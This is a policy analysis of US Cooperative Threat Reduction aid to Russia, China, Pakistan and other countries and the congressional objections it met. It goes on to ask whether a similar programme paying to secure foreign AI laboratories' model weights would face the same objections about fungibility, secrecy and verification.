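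The Livermore paper disputed the suggestion that the contacts had been uncontrolled and said elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Livermore had taken part in the exchanges and had a reputation to protect, but Prindle had described some of these controls before the scandal. A group of officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Council and other agencies set the policy and reviewed the results. Such a group can keep classified topics off the agenda, but it cannot ensure that no participant says too much at dinner or reveals something through the questions he asks.

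The wider espionage charges were also in dispute. An earlier American intelligence report had been more cautious than Cox's, according to the encyclopaedia article *Cox Report*, and China called the charges groundless. A critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) covered both the alleged theft of weapons secrets and the exchanges. The two are easy to confuse, but China could have stolen American designs through spies unconnected to the exchanges, and ending the exchanges would not have stopped them. Still, a committee that believed China was seeking these designs had good reason to distrust regular meetings between the two countries' bomb designers.

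Some cooperation continued after the report. Zhang wrote that the two governments worked together extensively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not directly on the security of China's nuclear weapons. He thought the work on civilian sites could help the military sites only to a limited extent, because the Americans did not know what was wrong there. In 2014 he proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with "less sensitive activities".

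Opponents of CTR spent years trying to cut aid to Russia and usually lost in conference. Opponents of the Chinese programme did more damage with less effort by charging that secrets had leaked. The programme had few projects to defend and no American contractors with large orders at stake. The Livermore paper said the programme's benefits were only just beginning, which was a good reason to continue it but left supporters with little to show for it.

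### Secret help for Pakistan

According to Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, American and Pakistani scientists were already meeting in 2000 to discuss codes that would prevent unauthorised use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reportedly began a larger, classified programme. It supplied intrusion detectors, identification systems, fencing, helicopters and night-vision goggles. It also trained Pakistani staff, gave Pakistan a model for screening nuclear workers, and helped pay for a training centre that was still unfinished years later.

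The New York Times made the programme public in November 2007. Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms* repeated the newspaper's figure of almost $100 million over six years. The Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, put the total for 2001 to 2007 at more than $100 million. Either figure comes to roughly $17 million a year, about 4 per cent of CTR's annual funding at the time.

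The administration had hidden the money in secret parts of the federal budget. It also persuaded The New York Times to hold the story for three years, as NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007) noted. Officials argued that publicity could damage the effort to secure the weapons, according to the NZ Herald. Secrecy kept the programme out of open debate, so there is no House vote to compare with the one on Solomon's ten conditions. Members who knew about the programme may have approved, or had objections they could not raise in public.

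The stronger public objections came from Pakistan. Grotto and Hammer wrote that some Pakistani leaders, and much of the public, suspected the Americans of wanting to spy on the arsenal or even seize it. American newspapers added to the suspicion by reporting that special forces stood ready to secure the weapons if extremists took over the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* quotes a Pakistani officer, Air Commodore Khalid Banuri, who called American access to the weapons sites a "red line". In November 2009 Pakistan's foreign ministry denied that it had ever discussed the security of the arsenal with American officials, although Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, had confirmed American help two years earlier.

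American law also limited what the United States could share. The administration considered offering permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a warhead from detonating without the right code. It decided that legal restrictions ruled this out, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, and advice on fitting a lock inside a warhead could easily become advice on the warhead itself. The Pakistanis were also wary of American locks, which they suspected might contain a secret "kill switch". Pakistan says it developed its own locks.

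These limits affected how useful the aid could be. Fences and alarms help against thieves from outside, but Pakistan also had to worry about officers and scientists with authorized access. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed how to build a bomb. American advice on screening staff addressed this danger more directly than fences did, without requiring Pakistan to show anyone its warheads.

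American officials could not check much of what the aid achieved, because Pakistan often withheld details of how or where it used the equipment. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had run intelligence at the Energy Department, said in 2009 that there was little transparency about the spending but still called it "money well spent". Congress had been much stricter about aid to Russia, demanding reports on the equipment and ordering the GAO to check them. By 2014 a former American official thought terrorists were very unlikely to obtain a Pakistani weapon, but he credited Pakistan's own precautions.

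### Fungibility in the Pakistan aid law

Congress did worry that American aid to Pakistan, and not just the help with nuclear security, could free Pakistani money for weapons. In September 2009 it passed the Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act, which Lugar had sponsored with John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The act authorised aid for education, health care, law enforcement and other purposes, and required the administration to assess every six months whether American assistance had "directly or indirectly aided the expansion of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program".

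The act named two ways that aid could support Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan could divert the aid itself, or it could move its own money from other work to the nuclear programme. Wallop had used the second possibility as an argument against Nunn-Lugar in 1991. This argument is stronger against aid for schools and police, which every government pays for anyway, than against aid for sensors that Pakistan might never have bought. The Congressional Research Service also thought Pakistan appeared to be expanding its production of nuclear material.

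Even so, Congress required only a report on this point. It did require the president to certify that Pakistan was still helping to dismantle the networks that supplied nuclear technology, a reasonable demand after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had sold enrichment technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Pakistanis objected to the act as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Kerry and Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that it was not meant to "micromanage" Pakistani military or civilian operations.

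Congress was probably less strict because the United States needed Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan. That reason no longer applies, and relations between the two countries have deteriorated. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jon Finer, a senior official in the Biden White House, said it was hard to see Pakistan's missile work as anything but "an emerging threat to the United States". In June 2025 two former officials wrote that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Pakistan was developing a missile able to reach the American mainland. If that is correct, an opponent of security aid to Pakistan could now make the case Hyde made about Russia in 1996.

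### Spending CTR money outside the former Soviet Union

In 2002 Lugar proposed letting the Defense Department use up to $50 million of its CTR funds outside the former Soviet Union, to deal with urgent threats. The Senate agreed and the Bush administration supported him. But the House objected, and the conference committee removed the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many House members objected again the next year, but the conference committee accepted the $50 million, about 11 per cent of the CTR budget for fiscal 2004, and allowed only short-term projects.

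The administration first used the authority in mid-2004, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. A short-term rule suits a job like this because the work ends when the stockpile is gone. The rule is much less suited to border controls or laboratory security, where guards need training and equipment needs repair for as long as there is something to protect.

Congress removed the restriction in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2008, under its new Democratic majorities. It also added $10 million for new projects and suggested work in Asia, the Middle East and North Korea. By 2013 the Defense Department was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. In 2013 Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican, introduced bills to make the Obama administration plan an expansion in the Middle East and North Africa. Congress required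 such a plan in the defence act for fiscal 2014.

The new recipients presented other problems, because CTR depends on the consent of the host government, which is hard to get during a civil war. When civil war broke out in Syria, the United States helped neighbouring countries strengthen their borders to keep chemical weapons from getting out. After Syria agreed in September 2013 to give up the weapons, the United States did its main work of destroying them outside the country. This avoided the usual dispute over access to a recipient's military sites, but it was possible only because the weapons could be moved.

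### Disputes over biological laboratories

CTR's biological work began with dismantling the old Soviet weapons complex in Russia. By fiscal 2016 it made up nearly 60 per cent of the programme's budget request. It paid for safer practices at laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens and for systems to detect disease, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. These systems are useful whether an outbreak starts naturally, in an accident or in an attack. But they look much like ordinary health aid, and supporters cannot count their results the way they counted missiles.

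After the Covid-19 pandemic began, some members of Congress feared that the United States might be funding research that could cause an outbreak. They focused on EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and had received CTR money for projects in other countries. From fiscal 2022, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding the group's work in China on research that the Chinese government supported, unless the defence secretary granted a waiver. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered an end to all federal funding in China, Iran and certain other countries for research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

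Like the earlier bans on officers' housing and defence conversion, these bans rule out an unpopular use of the money and leave the rest of the programme in place. But they reflect a different concern, because critics of virus research thought the funded work itself could kill people, a danger that auditing the spending would not address. Supporters of laboratory security can reply that better locks, ventilation and training reduce the chance of an accident. Their argument is stronger for projects that protect existing collections of pathogens than for projects that send researchers out to find new ones.

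Russia made a more serious accusation in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, that Ukrainian laboratories with Pentagon funding were developing biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine denied this, and United Nations disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. That November Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with Russia.

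Russia had an obvious interest in justifying its invasion, and it failed to persuade most of the council. But accusations against biological laboratories are easy to make and hard to disprove, because a laboratory that diagnoses anthrax may need to keep samples of it. The United States had faced the same difficulty with Russia in 2002, when it had to judge the work of laboratories it could not visit. Because American funding for Ukrainian laboratories was public, the American and Ukrainian governments could answer the charge with records, but Russia also had a list of laboratories to name.

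### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid, and the State Department then halted most foreign assistance. This exposed the department's own non-proliferation programmes, which depended on a foreign assistance account. For fiscal 2016 the department had requested about $154 million for them, including work on export controls and with scientists in Yemen, Pakistan and Iraq. CTR was better protected because its money came through the defence budget.

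CTR shrank even though it was in the defence budget. Its funding fell from $581.5 million for fiscal 2014 to $358.5 million for fiscal 2016, mostly because work in Russia and some other countries was ending. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $221 million, 62 per cent less than the fiscal 2014 figure. About three-fifths of that difference had appeared by fiscal 2016, so the aid cuts of 2025 cannot be the main explanation.

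In June 2026 the Senate and House armed services committees, both controlled by Republicans, approved the full $221 million CTR request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). In the 1990s a Republican majority on the House committee had cut the request almost every year, but by 2026 there was less to cut. The request was about 0.02 per cent of the Pentagon's discretionary budget, and none of it could go to Russia without a new law.

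A Senate vote to begin work on the bill failed on 14 July, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The act for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-60, therefore remained the latest in force. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the outgoing Congress had not agreed on a final bill by the middle of that month. The main disputes were over total defence spending and possible further military action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

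Both committees also wanted to know what the Pentagon was doing to reduce nuclear risks with China. The House committee asked for a report, and the Senate committee asked for a briefing that would cover Russia as well. Neither request included money or equipment for China.

### Hostility to Russia or to the spending?

| Recipient | Relation to the US | Openness | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
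| Russia, 1992–2014 | Former enemy | Public, with yearly votes | Freed money and Russian conduct | Aid continued for two decades under conditions |
| China, 1994–1999 | Rival | Public but unofficial | Leaked secrets | Exchanges between weapons laboratories ended |
| Pakistan, from 2001 | Wartime partner | Classified | Poor accounting; Pakistani fear of spying or seizure | Limited aid went ahead |
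| Albania, 2004 | Friendly | Public | Spending beyond the former Soviet Union | Small, short-term projects at first |

Albania is the best test of whether members objected to the spending itself. It was not building missiles to target the United States, and $50 million a year for all such countries together could not have freed much money for their armies. If hostility to Russia had been the only problem, the House should have accepted Lugar's proposal at once. Some members may have wanted to finish the work in Russia first, and others may have feared an aid programme with no natural end. Both are objections to the spending, whoever receives it. This resistance was fairly weak, since the House accepted the basic authority after one year and Congress dropped the short-term rule within five.

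The Chinese case shows that distrust of a recipient can end cooperation even when it involves no payment. It is unclear whether Congress would have accepted a paid programme in China if Cox had found no spying, since nobody proposed one on the Russian scale.

Pakistan's case is harder to interpret. The aid went ahead although Pakistan was expanding its arsenal, hid what it did with the equipment, and had let one of its scientists sell nuclear technology abroad. Solomon could easily have found grounds for ten conditions on it. The aid may have avoided a fight because of the war in Afghanistan, the small sums or the secrecy, all of which applied at once. An open programme would have shown more clearly what Congress was willing to pay for, but Pakistan might have refused to take part in one.

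## Would paying to secure foreign AI laboratories meet the same objections?

Model weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts as it trains an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Many companies therefore keep their weights secret and let customers use their models only over the internet.

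A government that stole a model's weights would get the finished model without paying to develop it. Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on relations with China that China might want to steal American weights, algorithms or chips to strengthen its own industry and undermine American influence. Criminals or terrorists could also use a stolen model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it might have none of the usual precautions against misuse. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but an owner may never notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

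The usual reference on securing AI laboratories is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from RAND, an American research institute. It describes 38 ways to attack a laboratory and sets five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 2 protects against skilled opportunists but not against criminal syndicates or dishonest employees, as Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Level 5 could plausibly defeat the most determined operations of the most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for reaching it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that AI companies could not yet stop well-resourced states from stealing their model weights.

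### Has anyone proposed security aid for foreign laboratories?

No one appears to have published a proposal for one government to pay for security at another country's AI laboratories, as the United States did at Russian weapons sites. The existing proposals would spend public money on domestic laboratories. Nevo wants the US government to fund small secure data centres and then help build full-sized ones for American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests direct funding, tax incentives, or government purchases from companies that reach a verified security level.

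Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, come closest to proposing security aid between rivals. They suggest that countries such as the United States and China could develop common standards for securing model weights. These could include ways for outsiders to check a laboratory's defences without seeing the weights, and they cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. But they suggest only joint research and standards, and neither side would pay for the other's guards or equipment.

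Other proposals would make security part of a wider agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends confining a model's weights to a few data centres so that monitors could track how people use the model. Each party would need to be able to verify the other's security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to check compliance.

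*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes pressure instead of payment. Countries that had joined a "Secure Chips Agreement" could withhold the best chips from any country that let unregulated developers operate. An article in Lawfare goes furthest towards sharing by proposing to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. The merger is meant to end the race by giving both countries the same models, so it would do little for the security of laboratories outside it.

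### The talks with China and the mood in Congress

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models," according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Nunn and Lugar had a similar worry about thieves selling Soviet warheads.

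Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

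None of these announcements mentioned money or security equipment. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to include technological cooperation, and Trump has said he does not want to share America's lead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the dialogue should stay a modest exchange of technical practices. Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI technology.

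In May 2024 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill on export controls for AI models. It would also have let the authorities stop Americans from working with foreigners on risky AI systems, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers unveil bill for easier AI model export controls* (2024). Such a rule could easily have covered an American engineer installing alarms in a Chinese laboratory, though the bill was not about security aid.

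Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, backed a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a security guide for American AI developers. He said foreign adversaries were racing "to steal and exploit" advanced AI, PYMNTS reported. IFP said in August 2026 that a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China was due to go into the annual defence authorization act. Most of the conditions on CTR were also set in that annual act, so anyone proposing security aid for Chinese laboratories would probably have to add it to a bill designed partly to slow those laboratories down.

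### Would the aid buy more computing?

The fungibility argument applies to a laboratory much as it did to Russia. If a company would have spent its own money on security, aid lets it spend that money on chips instead. There are no figures for what foreign laboratories would spend on security without aid, but American cost estimates give a rough idea of the amounts involved.

IFP quotes RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, or $277 million to $345 million at the size a large organisation would need. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion.

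If the United States gave a laboratory $345 million for security that the laboratory would otherwise have paid for itself, the laboratory would save less than 1 per cent of the cost of the one-gigawatt site. That money would still buy about 7,000 to 11,500 chips at the cluster's prices, a small share of a leading company's computing but more than many of its smaller competitors could afford.

A Chinese company might have trouble spending the money that way, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. IFP credits those controls with giving the United States about ten times as much AI computing power as China. But Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips through cloud services. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model this way, using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

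How much money the aid would free for other uses would depend on the kind of security. Any company with valuable weights has reason to pay for ordinary protection, so aid for passwords and guards would mostly replace its own spending. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on stronger defences because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because heavy spending puts them behind their competitors. He was writing about American companies, but Chinese ones probably have similar incentives. If so, aid for defences against foreign intelligence services would free little money, just as aid for guarding Russian plutonium probably freed little.

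The strongest defences are also very expensive. Nevo expects full-scale Level 5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, more than the $8.79 billion Congress authorised for CTR over 21 years. His figure is for building whole facilities, not for adding security to existing ones. If the United States built one in China, it would be providing a place to run advanced AI as well as protecting the weights, so critics could object without relying on the fungibility argument.

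### Companies that could pay for themselves

Supporters of CTR could say that Russia was too poor to do the work quickly. One gigawatt-scale data centre costs about five times as much as Russia's whole defence budget around 2000, so Solomon's question about why Russia could not pay for the work itself would be much harder to answer for one of the largest AI developers planning to build one.

Supporters would have to argue that the laboratory was unwilling rather than unable to pay. Nevo's account of companies' incentives makes this plausible, but it also suggests a cheaper solution, since Beijing could order Chinese laboratories to spend more on security. The United States might do better to ask for such an order than to pay for the work.

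Many of the recipients would also be private companies that compete with American ones. Critics had accused the conversion projects of subsidising the Russian arms industry, and the charge would be stronger against aid to a company that sells a rival product to American customers. Hiring American contractors would avoid giving the company cash, but the company would still benefit from their work.

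Members of Congress would also ask why the money should not go to American laboratories first, as Solomon had asked about housing for American troops. The need for better security at home is well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to protect their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

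The subsidy objection would be weaker for a university or a small company in a friendly country, which might not be able to afford good security. But the laboratories that need money most are unlikely to hold the most dangerous models, because those models are expensive to build.

### Guarding a system that stays in use

Dellums's argument for dismantling a hostile country's weapons does not apply to model weights, because security aid would leave the rival's AI system running. Guarded plutonium is a closer comparison than a dismantled missile, but stored plutonium does nothing until somebody builds a bomb with it, whereas the AI system would already be in use. The table's entries for model weights are inferred from how the technology works, because no aid for securing them exists.

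| | Dismantled missile | Guarded plutonium | Secured model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient keeps | Scrap metal | Material in storage | A working AI system |
| Effect on the recipient's own power | Lower | Little change | The same, or higher if theft would have helped its rivals |
| What a thief leaves behind | An empty silo | A shortfall in the accounts | The original files |

Securing foreign laboratories would also keep American spies out. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and what they use them for. A Chinese laboratory at Level 5 would by definition be hard for those agencies to enter, so the Pentagon could be paying to thwart them. Congress had less reason to worry about this in Russia, where better alarms at a plutonium store did not stop satellites from counting missile silos.

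The United States could compromise by paying only for protection that stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not the best intelligence services. This would preserve some American access, but it would also leave the weights open to Russian or North Korean services of similar skill. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask why the Americans wanted to stop there.

The United States has sometimes protected a rival's weapons for its own safety. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both sides wanted to avoid an accidental launch.

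RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the same case to argue for making Chinese AI safer, but also explains why Washington later refused to give Pakistan similar locks. There were legal problems, and officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, a laboratory that no longer feared theft might build more dangerous models, or lend them to the military sooner. A company in a close race would probably build them anyway, so this risk seems smaller for AI than it was for Pakistani warheads.

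### Secrets in both directions

The allegations in the Cox Report ended exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, even though those exchanges involved no aid money. The risk of leaking secrets would probably be the most damaging objection to AI security aid as well, because the people who install security systems need to see what they are protecting.

Stealing weights means moving very large files, but other secrets are much easier to take. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the methods behind better AI systems can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An American contractor installing a door lock could pick up a Chinese laboratory's methods, and a Chinese engineer could learn something from the contractor's questions. Chinese laboratories would have good reason to refuse such visits, as would American companies if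 China asked for the same access in return.

The aid could also reveal secrets. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same defences, Chinese hackers could look for flaws at home and then exploit them against American companies. Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some of its anti-tampering technology from American industry itself. It would be even more reluctant to give that technology to China.

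Bucknall and colleagues list the planting of hidden access as another risk of cooperation. Chinese officials could suspect that American security software contained a hidden switch, much as the Pakistanis suspected of American nuclear locks. Supporters could answer that the two sides should publish the software and pay researchers to find faults in it, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for systems that verify agreements. This would make a switch harder to hide, but would not help with equipment that the other side could not fully inspect.

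Sharing general standards would avoid most of these dangers. Bucknall and colleagues consider standards one of the safer subjects for cooperation because the parties can write down what they already know. RAND likewise prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. But standards cost little to write, so this safer form of help needs the least money from Congress.

### Models that anyone can download

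The question does not arise for some of the best-known Chinese models. Their developers have already published the weights, so paying to guard them against theft would accomplish nothing. Moonshot, for example, lets anyone download Kimi K3, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes.

Security could still matter before publication, while a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. It could also protect a model from sabotage during training, even if the company later publishes it. These are narrower tasks, and the second would do more to protect the model's users than to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

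The argument for aid would be stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their most capable models. Until then, the two governments may have more to discuss about testing models before release. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to improve their checks for security flaws, and argues that the two countries' concerns about such models are more alike than people assume.

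### The best case for paying

The strongest reason to pay is that theft by a third party could hurt both countries. Suppose a criminal group copied the weights of a secret Chinese model that was very good at breaking into computers. It could attack hospitals in Ohio as easily as those in Shanghai, and neither government could get the weights back. A warning through the new incident channel would help the victims prepare, but only if the laboratory had noticed the theft.

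This could become a danger soon. In August 2026 IFP estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones, and expected Chinese organisations to be able to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. Anthropic, an American company, had kept Mythos from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. A thief who found Anthropic too well defended could try to steal a similar model from a Chinese laboratory instead.

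Lugar's argument for paying to get the work done sooner also applies to model weights, and delay may do more harm in their case because a thief could copy the files without limit. But Lugar was dealing with a government that lacked money and had asked for help. China has not publicly asked the United States to pay for security at its laboratories, and it can afford to pay for a great deal itself.

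American money might therefore be better spent on equipment that a Chinese laboratory would never buy for itself, such as equipment that lets outsiders confirm that its weights are secure. A company gains little from being open to foreign inspectors, so this aid would free almost none of its money for other uses, and the United States would get information it could not otherwise obtain. But China would have to admit the inspectors, and Chinese officials might refuse them access to their best models, as Russia refused access to the dismantling of its warheads.

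Washington could also press other countries to secure their laboratories by threatening to withhold chips, as the proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement suggests. It had no comparable leverage over Russia's plutonium in the 1990s. But the threat is weaker against China than against most countries, because the United States already withholds many of the best chips. Offering to sell China more chips in return for better security would work better, though critics would call that a larger gift than the security aid.

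### What could a president certify?

If Congress ever approved such aid, it would probably want the president to certify first that certain conditions had been met. Its experience with Russia suggests that those conditions should concern the laboratory's security rather than Chinese policy in general.

Even among conditions about the laboratory, some would be much easier to check than others. The table lists possible methods, based partly on the proposals for verifying AI agreements and partly on how the United States checked its aid to Russia.

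| Possible certification | How Americans could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment is in place and working | Visits to the site | Visitors may see secrets |
| The laboratory meets an agreed security standard | Independent inspections and test attacks | Results may reveal weaknesses |
| The weights are only at named sites | Secure hardware and monitored connections | A hidden copy leaves nothing missing |
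| Nobody has stolen the weights | Laboratory records and intelligence | The owner may not know |
| The armed forces do not use the model | No reliable method | Use can take place at secret sites |

The second condition would be the most useful, because it concerns the result the United States would be paying for and does not depend on China's intentions. It would need a standard that both countries accepted. In the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, government agencies and industry groups already enforce common security rules, according to RAND research on how to do the same for AI. Those bodies can make the companies they oversee admit inspectors, but an American inspector in China would need Beijing's permission.

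Accounting for model weights would be harder than accounting for plutonium. An inspector at Mayak could weigh the plutonium and compare the result with the records, but weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so an inventory would not reveal a theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. A president who had to certify such security before releasing any money might be unable to release the funds meant to pay for it.

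The timing of certification would also need to change. Clinton's last certification of Russia covered a year, which was reasonable for fixed missile silos. A laboratory can train a new model or connect a new data centre within that time, so a certificate that was accurate in January might be out of date by June.
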